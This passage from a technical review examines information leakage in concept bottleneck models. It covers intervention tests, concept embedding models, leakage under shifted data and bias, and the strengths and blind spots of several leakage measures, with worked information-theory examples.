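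A good map doesn't rule out leakage either. In the example with jet-black and charcoal wings, the extra information is entirely in the wing, so the map would be perfect even though the score would leak a full bit about the species. Each map also covers only one prediction by one model, so good maps for a handful of birds provide little evidence about the rest.

### What an intervention test can prove

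Unlike the other checks, interventions test whether the label predictor can work from the concepts' intended values. Parisini and colleagues conclude that the test has perfect specificity but poor sensitivity, meaning that a model that does badly after correction has leaked, but one that does well may still have leaked.

The first half of this is slightly too strong, because inaccurate concept predictions can also cause a bad intervention score. Suppose the answer is concept A, but the encoder predicts A correctly only 60% of the time, with random errors. It always predicts concept B correctly, and B agrees with the answer 80% of the time. A label predictor that learns from these predictions does best by following B. Correcting A then changes nothing, so the model stays at 80% while the reference predictor gets 100%. The intervention score is 0.2, even though nothing has leaked. This can't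 explain the matched pairs, because their encoders were at least 99% accurate.

Small losses of accuracy partway through a series of corrections are even weaker evidence of leakage. Moreau and colleagues found that an independently trained model on news articles gained accuracy from the first few corrections, then levelled off and lost a little, even though its label predictor was trained only on true concepts.

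The second half of the conclusion holds up well. Extra information in a score affects accuracy only if it changes the model's top answer. The intervention score also allows for missing concepts, so it can miss a leak. The four-species bird model loses half its accuracy when its concepts are corrected, but the reference predictor also gets only 50%, so S_int = 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. A reviewer should therefore also compare the corrected accuracy with the model's original accuracy, which reveals the leak in this case. Even a clear failure doesn't show which concepts leak, or whether they leak information about the answer or about one another.

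A reviewer can make the test more demanding by deliberately entering wrong values, which should make a model that depends on its concepts perform worse. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) tested both correct and incorrect values, and found that models with cleaner concept representations, by its own measure, gained more from the former and lost more from the latter. It calls this responsiveness and warns against treating it as a direct measurement of leakage. The warning is justified, because the four-species model leaks and would still respond strongly to a wrong value for "black wings", the score it depends on completely.

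### Concept embedding models: more leakage, better response

Concept embedding models (CEMs) are the main case where a leaky design passes the intervention test. For each concept, a CEM computes two vectors from the image, one to represent the concept being present (ĉ⁺) and one for its being absent (ĉ⁻). It also computes a probability p that the concept is present, and mixes the vectors accordingly:

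ĉʷ = p·ĉ⁺ + (1 − p)·ĉ⁻.

The label predictor receives the mixed vectors. Users see and correct only p.

When a user sets p to 1, the label predictor gets ĉ⁺ in full, but the model computed ĉ⁺ from the image, so it can still contain anything the encoder put there. For the concept "black wings", the vector for a jet-black wing can differ from the vector for a charcoal one, and the model can still use that difference to tell species A from species B after the correction. In an ordinary CBM, setting the concept to 1 would erase the difference. A CEM can therefore leak heavily in both vectors and still have an intervention score near zero, as Parisini and colleagues found.

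Training can make the response to corrections look even better. Designers usually expose CEMs to random corrections during training to teach them to respond. This rewards the model for putting more information about the answer into whichever vector matches the true value of the concept. When a user later corrects a concept, the label predictor receives that vector, so accuracy rises partly because of the leak. Parisini and colleagues call this alignment leakage. They found it on the bird data and the three-number task, but not on their other three datasets. CEMs trained without corrections tend to respond to them only mildly.

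The displayed probabilities can also show little leakage while the vectors leak. As Parisini and colleagues increased the concept supervision, the leakage in p fell, much as it does in an ordinary CBM, but the vectors came to contain more information about other concepts. Parisini and colleagues also cite bird models that kept essentially the same task accuracy when trained with up to 90% of the concepts removed, so the named concepts can't account for most of that accuracy.

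### Leakage on shifted data

A leak that survives correction may do no visible harm on ordinary test images, because the leaked information is usually right for those images. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) trained models on normal photographs, added specks of random noise to the test photographs, and then corrected the concepts. A person can still recognize the concepts in a mildly noisy photograph, so human corrections should help.

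The CEMs did significantly worse on noisy photographs than on clean ones even after every concept had been set to its correct value. In ordinary CBMs, accuracy on clean and noisy photographs converged as the corrections accumulated. This must happen because full correction replaces the whole bottleneck with the same constants in both cases. In a CEM, the noise still affects the vectors after correction, so the label predictor receives inputs unlike any it was trained on. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning, and they also found it with blurred, shrunken and distorted images.

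With only a quarter of the bird concepts available, a CEM classified 74% of clean test birds correctly, compared with 56% for an ordinary CBM. With noise in 5% of the pixels and no corrections, the CEM's accuracy fell to 24%. Noise hurts every image network, so leakage doesn't explain the whole drop, and the fair test is whether corrections can reverse it. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose as a minimum standard that, after a user supplies some concepts, the model should do at least as well as the best classifier that sees only those concepts. CEMs often fell short of this standard on noisy images.

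The same paper proposes MixCEM, which splits each concept's vector into a part that is the same for every image and a part that varies with the image. It shrinks the second part when the model is unsure of the concept, which tends to happen on unfamiliar images. On noisy photographs of animals, with a tenth of the concepts available, this improved accuracy after expert corrections by up to about 48% over a CEM. Accuracy didn't always return to its level on clean images, and MixCEM can't help where the noise makes a concept unreadable to the expert as well.

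A leaky ordinary CBM tends to fail when someone corrects its concept predictions, which a reviewer can discover before release. A leaky CEM may respond well to corrections on the test set but not when the data shifts. Anyone who relies on intervention results for a CEM should therefore repeat the interventions on shifted data.

### Leakage and open bias

People sometimes hope that a bottleneck will make a model fairer, since concepts like "a stove" and "a ladder" leave out a person's face and sex. Tong and colleagues tested this on their 200 activities, using about 20,800 photographs of men and women. They measured bias amplification, which is how much better one can guess a person's gender from the model's answers than from the true answers, after adding random errors to the true answers to match the model's accuracy.

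Bias amplification was 8.68% for an ordinary classifier on CLIP's image features, 8.19% for the CBM, and 7.12% for CLIP without further training. The CBM's task accuracy was 41.5%, compared with 44.1% for the ordinary classifier. The bottleneck therefore blocked very little gender information, although most of its concepts have no obvious connection with gender.

Not all of this is leakage. Suppose the model correctly detects neckties and counts them towards "lecturing" because most of the lecturers in the training photographs are men in ties. This spurious correlation may well be unfair, but it is not leakage, because the necktie label accounts for everything the score contributes. A reviewer can see the weight and object to it, and a user who changes "necktie" to no will remove its effect. Passing on only yes or no would leave the bias unchanged. It would be leakage if the score for "an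 oven" were slightly higher whenever a woman was in the picture, whether or not there was an oven, and a reviewer could not tell this from the concept's name.

Tong and colleagues tried to remove the open kind by deleting the concepts that looked most biased and retraining the model. To their surprise, it became no fairer. They attribute this to the retrained model using gender information in the remaining scores. When they instead set the suspect concepts to zero in the trained model, so that it could not adapt, bias amplification fell by 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points.

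This result fits leakage but doesn't prove it. The list started with nearly 2,000 concepts, and a retrained model could combine many correctly detected concepts that each correlate weakly with gender, such as "football" or "a blow dryer". Without human concept labels to compare the scores with, nobody can work out how much of the bias came from leakage and how much from these correlations. The experiment does show that a reviewer can't make this kind of model fair by removing suspicious concepts from the list.

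### Bottlenecks in language models

Most of the evidence so far comes from image classifiers, many of them small and trained on artificial tasks. Text classifiers seem to leak in the same way. Moreau and colleagues ran tests on news and encyclopedia datasets using CLIP text encoders. With the smaller encoder, the average concept score in two existing designs carried extra information equal to 21–45% of the answer's entropy.

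They also tried interventions on articles with pictures. As in the matched pairs, one of those two designs was almost as accurate as an ordinary network (98.3% against 98.5%) but lost accuracy as the corrections accumulated. However, the "correct" values were similarity scores from other models, so the test measured agreement with those models rather than with human judgement. The larger of the two CLIP models had only 395 million parameters, which is small by the standards of current language models.

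In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) built a concept layer into a larger model, Llama 3, a text-generating language model with eight billion parameters. The concepts were topics or sentiments, such as "sport" or "negative". Because no short list of concepts is enough to choose the next word, they added a layer of unlabelled units beside the concepts. They trained one version with a penalty that discouraged the unlabelled units from containing information about the concepts, and one without it.

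On DBpedia, a set of encyclopedia entries in 14 categories, the two versions recognised the concept in a text with 99.2% and 99.3% accuracy. To test control, Sun and colleagues set one concept to a high value and the others to zero, then had the model write. The version with the penalty wrote about the chosen category 76% of the time, and the other version 21%. The gap was smaller but still large on their other three datasets. Once again, concept accuracy did not show which model used its concepts. The likely cause here, though, is the side channel through the unlabelled units, and Sun and colleagues did not measure whether the named scores also carried extra information.

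Their text classifiers have a different problem, which comes from the labels. An automatic method first scored how well each concept fitted a text. A correction step then set the score to zero if the concept belonged to a different class from the text. So if "amazing flavors" is on the list for positive restaurant reviews, its training label is zero in every negative review, even one that praises the food. This step raised accuracy by 3.5% on average. It may not count as leakage under the formal definition, because the label itself now contains information about the text's class, but it would still mislead a person reading the score. Human raters might not notice, because they judged whether the texts with the highest scores for a concept matched its name. Those texts could all match even if other texts that fitted the concept scored zero.

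The evidence for leakage is therefore strong for small image models and reasonable for text classifiers of up to a few hundred million parameters. For language models that write text, these experiments show that a model can recognise a concept almost perfectly and still make little use of it when writing. They don't establish how much hidden information the named concepts carry.

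## How is leakage measured, and what do the measures miss?

Leakage concerns what a model's concept scores contain, which the usual performance checks don't measure directly. Several more direct measures estimate the information in the scores and compare it with the information in the true concepts. These measures differ in which scores are evaluated together and what is used as the truth, and each can miss leaks that another would find.

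### From accuracy to bits

Sometimes accuracy alone shows that at least a certain amount of information has leaked. In the digit experiment, which *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) also uses as its example of leakage, the label predictor classified digits as odd or even with 69% accuracy using two concepts. The correct values of those concepts contain no information about whether a digit is odd or even, so the predictor's above-chance accuracy came entirely from leaked information.

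Fano's inequality converts this accuracy into bits. For a yes-or-no answer and an error rate e, it states that

H(Y|Ĉ) ≤ h(e), where h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e).

Anyone who has the model's guess needs only one more fact to know the answer, which is whether the guess is wrong. That fact contains h(e) bits on average. Here e = 0.31, so

h(0.31) = 0.31 × 1.690 + 0.69 × 0.535 ≈ 0.893.

Odd and even digits were equally common, so H(Y) = 1 bit and I(Ĉ;Y) ≥ 1 − 0.893 = 0.107 bits. The scores therefore contained at least a tenth of the information needed to tell whether a digit was odd or even. This bound is low for an accuracy of 69% because the first few points above chance require little information. An accuracy of 60% requires at least 0.03 bits, while 90% requires at least 0.53.

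The result is a minimum because the label predictor may not have used all the information in the scores. This makes the method less useful when the true concepts are informative about the answer. If they had carried 0.2 bits about it, finding at least 0.107 bits in the scores would not have shown any leakage.

### Single scores and pairs

Parisini and colleagues proposed two measures that estimate the information itself. The concepts-task leakage score (CTL) compares how much a predicted concept and the true concept reveal about the answer. The interconcept leakage score (ICL) does the same for what two concepts reveal about each other. Moreau and colleagues write them as

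CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ;y) − I(cᵢ;y)] / H(y))

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ;ĉⱼ) − I(cᵢ;cⱼ)] / √(H(ĉᵢ)·H(ĉⱼ))).

In the example with four bird species, the true value of "black wings" gives 1 bit about the species, the leaky score gives 2, and H(Y) is 2 bits. CTL is therefore (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. The same model's intervention score was zero, so CTL detects a leak that the intervention score missed.

CTL measures a net change. The chain rule of information theory gives

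I(ĉ;y) − I(c;y) = I(y;ĉ|c) − I(y;c|ĉ).

The first term on the right is the information the score adds to the true concept, and the second is the information it has lost from it, so the two can cancel. Suppose the "black wings" score instead indicates whether the bird has a crest, which is true of species A and C. It gives 1 bit about the species, the same as the true concept, so CTL is zero even though the score has nothing to do with wings. Concept accuracy would reveal this error, since it would be 50%. A score that is somewhat inaccurate and somewhat leaky is harder to spot, so CTL is most reliable when the concepts are accurate.

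Papers usually report CTL averaged over all concepts and ICL averaged over all pairs. Averaging can hide a concentrated leak. If one of 112 concepts has a CTL of 0.5 and the rest have a CTL of zero, the average is about 0.004. A reviewer should also look at the individual values.

The estimates also depend on how finely the method distinguishes between scores. The simplest method sorts scores into bins and counts how often each answer occurs in each bin. In the cat-and-dog example, the model encoded the answer in the difference between 0.99 and 0.97. With ten equal bins, both scores fall in the bin from 0.9 to 1, so the measured leakage is zero. Moreau and colleagues avoid bins by replacing each data point with a small bell curve and adding the curves to estimate how the scores are distributed. They then compare that distribution with the one for each answer. This method still requires choosing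 the width of the curves, and wide curves can also hide small differences between scores.

Parisini and colleagues tested whether CTL predicts how a model behaves by comparing it with the results of interventions. In eight settings, the correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, so models with more measured leakage tended to respond worse to corrections. This is good evidence that CTL measures something relevant. Interventions also miss some leaks, so we shouldn't expect perfect agreement, and we can't tell from a correlation of 0.49 which of the two measures was inaccurate.

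Parisini and colleagues also concluded that CTL and ICL are more robust and reliable than the existing alternatives. One of these is the oracle impurity score (OIS), which resembles ICL. To compute it, one trains a model to predict the true concepts from the predicted scores and records how much each score helps with each concept. One then does the same using the true concepts as inputs, and compares the two tables of results. In the version that Debole and colleagues use,

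OIS = (2/k) · Σᵢⱼ |Rᵢⱼ − Rᵢⱼ^(true)|²,

where k is the number of concepts, Rᵢⱼ is how useful score i is for predicting concept j, and Rᵢⱼ^(true) is how useful the true concept i is. The related niche impurity score measures how well one can predict a concept from the scores that should have least to do with it.

OIS squares the differences, so it rises whether a score contains too much information about another concept or too little. An encoder that makes ordinary mistakes will therefore get a positive OIS without leaking. This probably explains why Parisini and colleagues found that OIS was above zero even for hard models. OIS is better treated as a measure of how far the learned concepts differ from the true ones, with leakage as one possible cause.

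CTL and ICL often rise together. Moreau and colleagues found a strong correlation between them in jointly trained models of news articles with pictures. This makes sense because a score can reveal more about the answer by containing information about other relevant concepts. But measuring only one of the two would be risky, since their evidence for the link comes from one dataset and one kind of model.

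### The whole bottleneck at once

A more complete measure considers all the scores together:

I(y;ĉ|c) = H(y|c) − H(y|ĉ,c).

Conditional mutual information measures how many more bits the predicted concept scores provide about the answer once every true concept is known. It closely matches the definition of leakage, but it is hard to estimate. With 112 yes-or-no concepts, there are 2¹¹² possible combinations, too many to count how often each answer occurs with each one.

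Makonnen and colleagues estimate leakage by training two classifiers to predict the answer, one from the true concepts alone and the other from the true concepts and the predicted scores. A classifier's average log loss (the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer) estimates the uncertainty that remains, so the difference between the two losses estimates the leakage. This works only if the classifiers' probabilities are realistic, so they first rescale the probabilities on separate data.

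Neither classifier is perfect, and each one's average loss on a large test set is higher than the true uncertainty by some excess. The estimate is therefore

true leakage + (excess loss with c alone) − (excess loss with c and ĉ).

The second classifier has more inputs, so it can overfit more easily on a small dataset, which lowers the estimate. The estimate can even be negative, which is impossible for true mutual information.

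To test the method, Makonnen and colleagues built artificial data in which they controlled the leakage. Each example had 500 or 2,500 features. The first b features determined the true concepts, while the others leaked into the "predicted" scores and influenced the answer. Increasing b should therefore reduce leakage. They tried 30 values of b in each configuration and averaged five runs for each value.

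The estimates fell as b rose in nearly every configuration. They were steadier with more data and less noise, and followed the expected trend more closely with 2,500 features than with 500. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, gave the most reliable results. A simple neural network did reasonably well with little noise but became more erratic otherwise. A few estimates were negative, all in the smallest setting.

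These tests show that the method can usually distinguish more leakage from less. They don't show that an estimate of 0.3 bits, for example, is accurate, because Makonnen and colleagues checked only the trend. The method is therefore safer for comparing similar models on the same data than for certifying that a model leaks less than some limit. Parisini and colleagues found that the number of dimensions biases estimates for concept embedding models, which pass on vectors, so these estimates can't be compared directly with those for models that pass on single numbers.

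*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* presents a way to estimate the same quantity and locate the leak. It begins with a decision tree that predicts the answer from the true concepts through a series of yes-or-no questions. Each route through the tree ends at a group of examples, called a leaf. The method then checks whether the encoder's probabilities for the concepts on that route can divide the leaf further. The minimum group size stays the same, so a new division should come from the extra information in the probabilities, not from a looser limit.

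If a probability divides a group s into s₁ and s₂, the estimated leakage is the information gain:

H(y_s) − [ (|s₁|/|s|)·H(y_s₁) + (|s₂|/|s|)·H(y_s₂) ].

In the four-species example, the true concept puts A and B in one leaf, where the remaining uncertainty is 1 bit. Splitting that leaf on whether the black-wings score is above 0.95 separates them completely, so the gain is 1 bit. Unlike an average over the whole dataset, the split also shows the reviewer which species the leak affects and which cut-off the model can use. However, the method needs trees small enough to read, and it finds only leaks that a tree can exploit.

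### Concepts that shouldn't help

Another approach is to look at concepts that are irrelevant to the answer, since good predictions from them must come from somewhere else. Debole and colleagues extended this idea to the whole bottleneck. They sort the concepts by how strongly the true values correlate with the answer, weakest first. They then train two linear classifiers on the first ℓ concepts, one using the true values and the other using the predicted scores. The gap is the second classifier's F1 score minus the first's. They repeat this for every ℓ from 1 to k and compute

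LEAK = (1/(k·Z)) · Σ_ℓ max(gap_ℓ, 0),

where Z is 1 minus the average F1 score from the true concepts. LEAK is 0 if the predicted scores never do better than the true concepts, and 1 if they always allow perfect classification.

On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task was to predict a person's recorded gender from 39 other attributes. A standard CBM had a LEAK of 0.41, while a model that learned its concepts from a vision-language model's labels had 0.99, although both were equally good at the task. For the standard CBM, the largest jumps came from the scores for "big lips" and "bald". The gap remained positive even with all 39 concepts, so the scores contained information about gender that a linear classifier could not get from the true attributes.

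The results on the bird data are harder to interpret. A model trained on similarity scores from CLIP had a LEAK of only 0.01, against 0.10 for the standard CBM, and classified birds about equally well. Yet its concepts were much more mixed up. On a scale where 1 means each score relates to a single true concept, it got 0.19 and the CBM got 0.75. Like CTL, LEAK measures a net advantage over the true concepts, so if a score loses more information about its own concept than it gains from elsewhere, the gap is negative and the formula sets it to zero.

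In *Measuring and Addressing Information Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schoen, Abeloos and Herbin (2025) introduced irrelevant concept contribution (ICC), which measures how much a model's decisions rely on concepts irrelevant to them. ICC could help with cases like the photograph of frying, where hundreds of tiny contributions decided the answer. The researchers also report that models can reach state-of-the-art accuracy on commonly used datasets when only relevant concepts contribute positively.

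That is a useful property, but a model could use only relevant concepts and still leak information through every one of them, as the four-species model does with "black wings".

### A leak that no single score contains

Measures that look at one score or one pair at a time have a deeper blind spot. As an illustration, suppose the "fur" and "tail" scores in the cat-and-dog example follow this pattern instead, with all four rows equally common:

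| Animal | Score for "fur" | Score for "tail" |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Cat | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Dog | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Dog | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The "fur" score is 0.99 for half the cats and half the dogs, so on its own it doesn't help predict the animal. The same is true of "tail". Neither score helps predict the other, since "tail" is equally likely to be 0.99 or 0.97 whatever "fur" is. CTL and ICL are therefore both exactly zero. But the two scores match for every cat and differ for every dog, so together they determine the animal. I(y;ĉ|c) correctly measures this exclusive-or pattern as 1 bit.

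A small neural network can use this code, but a linear label predictor cannot, because no weighted sum with one cut-off separates the cats from the dogs. The gap test of Debole and colleagues uses linear classifiers, so it would also give zero, and they acknowledge that a linear classifier can miss nonlinear relationships between concepts. The tree method has trouble too, because splitting the animals by either score alone gains no information, so a tree that chooses one split at a time has no basis for choosing the first.

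Checking larger groups of scores doesn't fully solve the problem, because a similar code can spread the answer over ten scores so that any nine of them reveal nothing. Only a measure of the whole bottleneck is sure to include all ten, and even then a classifier has to learn the pattern from limited data. Ordinary training will probably produce simpler codes first, so this example shows that a measurement of zero can miss leakage, not how typical models behave. The risk is greatest for models with flexible label predictors.

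### When the labels contain the answer

Every measure that compares predicted concepts with true ones depends on the labels used as ground truth. In the usual version of the bird data, the concept labels together identify the species, so H(y|c) = 0. I(y;ĉ|c) is therefore zero for every model, however much information its scores leak.

CTL can still be positive on the same data because it is computed for each concept separately. The true value of "striped breast" gives at most 1 bit about the species, while its predicted score could give several. CTL therefore detects information that belongs under another concept's name as well as information missing from the entire concept list, while the conditional measure detects only the latter.

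The labels that annotators gave to individual photographs lead to a different result. Saralajew and colleagues trained several classifiers on these labels, and the best one identified the species only 37.5% of the time. Common CBMs exceed 70%, so by this reference much of their accuracy seems to come from surplus information. They treat 37.5% as a rough guide rather than a strict limit, because the individual labels are noisy and a yes-or-no label can't record the degree to which a photograph shows a property. A leakage figure for the bird data means little unless one knows which set of labels it used.

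Automatic labels raise a similar problem. Moreau and colleagues used similarity scores from other models as labels, and these scores may already contain information about an article's category beyond the named concept. Any such information raises I(c;y) and so lowers CTL, even though the label predictor's input is no cleaner.

### A low score from a bypassed bottleneck

CTL, ICL and I(y;ĉ|c) would not show that a model uses its concepts, even if they were estimated perfectly. Their formulas contain the predicted concepts, the true concepts and the true answer y, but not the model's own answer ŷ. If a model displayed perfectly clean concepts but ignored them and predicted from the image, all three measures would be zero.

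Something similar happened in the benchmark by Skirzyński and colleagues. The task was to classify pictures of fictional robots as "Glorps" or "Drents" from body parts such as antennae and feet. They trained four kinds of model on 12 concepts that did not cover every foot shape in the test pictures. Two were an ordinary CBM and a CEM. The others were ProbCBM, which represents each concept as a probability distribution over vectors, and ECBM, an energy-based model that learns how well images, concepts and answers fit together.

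They also intervened on each model by rounding its concept predictions to yes or no. Rounding doesn't switch any prediction between yes and no, so a fall in accuracy shows that the model was relying on something the rounding removed.

| Model | CTL | ICL | Change in accuracy with its own rounded concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 0.0523 | 0.0124 | 0.0% |
| CEM | 0.0982 | 0.0240 | −18.0% |
| ProbCBM | 0.1084 | 0.0414 | −17.7% |
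| ECBM | 0.0017 | 0.0000 | −6.0% |

Skirzyński and colleagues explain that the ECBM scores near zero for leakage because it predicts the answer from the image and uses its concepts only when someone intervenes. Training is therefore unlikely to put extra information in the concept scores. When they replaced the 12 concepts with ones that CLIP had labelled, switching to the model's own rounded concepts made the ECBM perform 44.5% worse on the robots they intervened on.

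The CBM shows the opposite mismatch, since its scores contained some surplus information but rounding them changed nothing. Its label predictor probably never used the extra detail because it was built to take yes-or-no values. CTL can therefore detect information that the label predictor doesn't use, and it can also miss information that bypasses the scores. The leakage figures come from one training run per model, so small differences between them are weak evidence. The ECBM's result is more convincing because the model's design explains it.

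A test for reliance has to include the model's own predictions. Saralajew and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the displayed concept scores and compared its accuracy with the model's. A CEM trained on the labels of individual bird photographs got 67.5% right, while the classifier got 52.2%. A classifier given the hidden concept vectors got 68.6%, so the information behind the CEM's extra accuracy was in the vectors.

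With the usual species-wide labels, the gap between the CEM and the classifier was 7.2 points. The ordinary CBM had a gap of 3.6 points, even though its label predictor receives only the concept predictions. Saralajew and colleagues suggest that part of this gap may come from differences in how the two predictors were trained. The comparison seems to have an error of a few points, so the 15-point gap is much stronger evidence of leakage than the 7-point one. A gap of zero wouldn't rule out leakage, because two predictors can be equally accurate while disagreeing about individual birds.

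They also tested the CEM by blurring the part of the bird that a concept describes. The concept's score fell by only 0.034 on average, hardly more than when they blurred a random area, but the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases. The blurred region therefore contained information that affected the prediction but was not reflected in the concept's score. The sidechannel independence score measures more directly how much a prediction depends on information that bypasses the concept scores.

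## Do yes-or-no concepts stop the leak?

Most of the leaks described so far depend on small differences between scores, such as 0.98 for one black wing and 0.88 for another. Thresholding stops those leaks by turning every score above 0.5 into a 1 and every other score into a 0 before passing them to the label predictor. But wrong concept values can still carry information, and how much of it a model can use depends largely on whether its label predictor learned from true concepts or predicted ones.

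### What thresholding removes

In the four-species example, thresholding changes the black-wings scores for A and B to 1, so accuracy falls to 50%, as it does when a user corrects the concept. Thresholding also removes the cat-and-dog codes, including the exclusive-or version, which measures of single scores and pairs of scores miss. The scores in that version were all 0.97 or 0.99, so every animal now gets a yes for both "fur" and "tail". Such leaks are removed even if no one has found them.

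Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues tested this in *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models*, using their own version of the digit experiment with no 3s or 4s in the data. Their label predictor gave each image the most common answer among the three training images with the closest concept scores. It correctly labeled digits as odd or even 67% of the time with soft scores and 50.5% of the time, about chance, with thresholded scores.

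Some hard models sample instead of thresholding. In the version that Havasi and colleagues use, the label predictor learns from true concepts only. To classify a new image, the model draws many yes-or-no lists at random according to the encoder's probabilities, predicts an answer from each list, and averages the predictions:

p(y|x) = Σ_c p(c|x) · p(y|c).

The decimals still affect the result here, but only as probabilities. Suppose the predictor has learned that black wings mean A or B with equal probability, and that other wings mean C or D. A score of 0.98 then gives A and B 49% each, and a score of 0.88 gives them 44% each. The lower score makes both A and B less likely, but neither score helps distinguish A from B.

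### Random concepts that predict the answer

Parisini and colleagues hold that a hard model with independent training cannot leak, by construction. Based on an experiment with meaningless concepts, Mahinpei and colleagues had earlier concluded that leakage may always be a problem when the encoder is opaque, whatever form the concepts take.

The researchers trained a model to tell even digits from odd ones, using 500 images each of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7 for training and as many for testing. To make a concept, they gave each of the 784 pixels a random weight between 0 and 1 and computed the weighted sum of the pixel values for every image. They then picked a random cut-off between the lowest and highest sums in the training set. The concept was true of images whose sums fell below the cut-off and false of the rest. Each concept therefore divides the space of images with a randomly placed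 flat boundary, or hyperplane.

For the soft version, they trained an encoder to predict these concepts and then trained a second network to predict the answer from the encoder's probabilities. For the hard version, they trained a network of the same design on the concepts' yes-or-no labels. They averaged ten runs for each number of concepts:

| Random concepts | Accuracy with soft concepts | Accuracy with hard concepts | Difference in points |
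|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.16% | 55.76% | 3.4 |
| 2 | 71.57% | 65.31% | 6.3 |
| 5 | 80.62% | 72.19% | 8.4 |
| 10 | 82.69% | 73.29% | 9.4 |
| 50 | 89.68% | 78.18% | 11.5 |
| 100 | 92.39% | 78.27% | 14.1 |

A similar network that used the pixels directly got 99%. Soft concepts did better than hard ones at every size, and the gap kept growing. These results don't support the claim in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) that hard concepts cause significantly more leakage than soft ones.

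The geometry described earlier explains the soft column. Each score passes on one coordinate of the image, and 784 independent coordinates would determine every pixel. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) makes a similar point about image features. If flat boundaries can separate the classes in a d-dimensional space, a number of random concept vectors proportional to d will very probably preserve that separation.

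The hard column is more surprising, because 78% is high for arbitrary questions. But all the pixel weights were positive, so each sum mostly measures how much ink the digit contains. Zeros and sixes tend to contain more ink than ones and sevens. Whether an image has less than a certain amount of ink is therefore a fair clue to whether its digit is even, and a hundred such questions with different cut-offs measure the ink quite precisely. This would also explain why going from 50 to 100 concepts added only 0.09 points.

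None of that 78% is leakage in the formal sense, because the hard network received the true labels and its inputs couldn't contain more information than those labels. The leakage appears in the last column, where replacing the labels with the encoder's probabilities for the same concepts raised the score by up to 14 points.

So the two groups are mostly talking about different problems. The experiment shows that enough yes-or-no facts can predict an answer even if no person would accept them as reasons for it. Neither thresholding the scores nor changing them in any other way can fix that. Someone has to judge whether the concepts are relevant, which is a concern for models with hundreds of automatically generated concepts.

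### Which part learned from what

The experiment doesn't settle what happens when a hard model uses predicted concepts. A model that gets every yes-or-no concept right passes on exactly what the labels contain, so extra information can leak only through its mistakes, which can be informative.

Suppose species A and B have black wings and dark tails, and C and D have neither. The true values are (1, 1) for A and B and (0, 0) for C and D, so the best possible accuracy at predicting species from them is 50%. Now suppose the encoder always gets the tail wrong for B and D. Its output is (1, 1) for A, (1, 0) for B, (0, 0) for C and (0, 1) for D, which identifies all four species. If these were two concepts in a list of 112, these mistakes would lower average concept accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

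Whether the model can exploit this depends on its training:

- With independent training, the label predictor has only seen (1, 1) and (0, 0). It has had no chance to learn that (1, 0) means B, and the encoder has had no reason to make the mistake.
- With sequential training on thresholded predictions, the encoder still has no reason to make the mistake. But if it happens to make it regularly, the label predictor can learn what it means.
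- With joint training, the task loss rewards the encoder for making useful mistakes and the label predictor for reading them.

The original digit model leaked through its soft scores despite sequential training. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) calls sequential training a "zero-leakage protocol" because the task loss never reaches the encoder, but this is too strong as a general description.

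Even the claim about independent training needs a qualification. Suppose a hypothetical task has equal numbers of ducks and gulls and one concept, "wet feathers", which is true of 60% of the ducks and 40% of the gulls. The photographs are too small to show whether feathers are wet. An encoder trained only on the concept labels does best by recognising the bird and scoring every duck 0.6 and every gull 0.4. Thresholding turns these scores into a yes for every duck and a no for every gull. The label predictor has learned from the true concepts that wet feathers make a duck more likely, so it predicts "duck" for every yes and "gull" for every no, and is right every time. With the true concept, it would be right only 60% of the time.

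This model uses hard concepts and its two parts were trained independently, but it still leaks nearly one bit. Similar conditions can arise in real data. Havasi and colleagues note that a bird's belly colour may determine its species without being visible in the photograph. However, the leak is easy to detect, because the concept is right only 60% of the time and correcting it lowers the model's accuracy from 100% to 60%. Independent training with hard concepts therefore rules out a learned code and makes concept accuracy a much better check than it is for soft models.

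### How much could the mistakes carry?

Concept accuracy would have to be very high to rule out leakage on its own. Suppose a model has 100 yes-or-no concepts and gets exactly three wrong for each image, about the error rate of the bird models. The number of ways to choose which three is

100 × 99 × 98 / (3 × 2 × 1) = 161,700,

and log₂ 161,700 ≈ 17.3 bits. Naming one of 200 equally likely species takes log₂ 200 ≈ 7.6 bits, so the choice of mistakes has more than enough room for the answer. Even two mistakes would do, since there are 4,950 ways to place them, or about 12.3 bits.

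The label predictor doesn't need to be told which values are wrong, although this calculation seems to assume that it is. With a suitable code, it can read the message from the list of values alone. Take three concepts, and let one bit be whether the first and third values agree and another be whether the second and third agree. Changing the first value alters only the first bit, changing the second alters only the second bit, and changing the third alters both. The encoder can therefore send any two-bit message by changing at most one value, whatever the true values are. Larger versions send more bits per mistake. Changing at most one of 63 concepts can send 6 bits, and changing at most one of another 31 can send 5, for a total of 11 bits with at most two mistakes in 94 concepts.

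These figures are upper limits on how much extra information could fit, and they don't show that any trained model uses that capacity. Ordinary joint training would also have trouble finding such a code, because the threshold is a step function that is flat everywhere except at 0.5. A small change to the encoder's weights usually leaves the output the same, so gradient descent gets no signal about which mistakes would help the final prediction. Some methods estimate a gradient anyway, and a designer who uses one to train a hard model jointly has less reason to assume that its mistakes carry no extra information.

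### Predicting the concepts in sequence

Hard models usually lose some accuracy even when their concept lists are complete. Havasi and colleagues attribute this loss to encoders that predict each concept separately. For example, if an animal in a blurry photograph is equally likely to have fur or scales, sampling the two concepts separately gives it both a quarter of the time and neither a quarter of the time.

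Their solution is an autoregressive encoder, which predicts the concepts in order and uses the values it has already drawn:

p(c|x) = p(c₁|x) · p(c₂|x, c₁) · … · p(c_k|x, c₁, …, c_{k−1}).

For the blurry photograph, the encoder might first draw "yes" for fur and then give scales a probability of zero. If it draws "no" for fur, it gives scales a probability of one. Each sample therefore describes a possible animal. The model draws 200 samples and averages the label predictor's predictions over them. The label predictor still learns only from true concepts.

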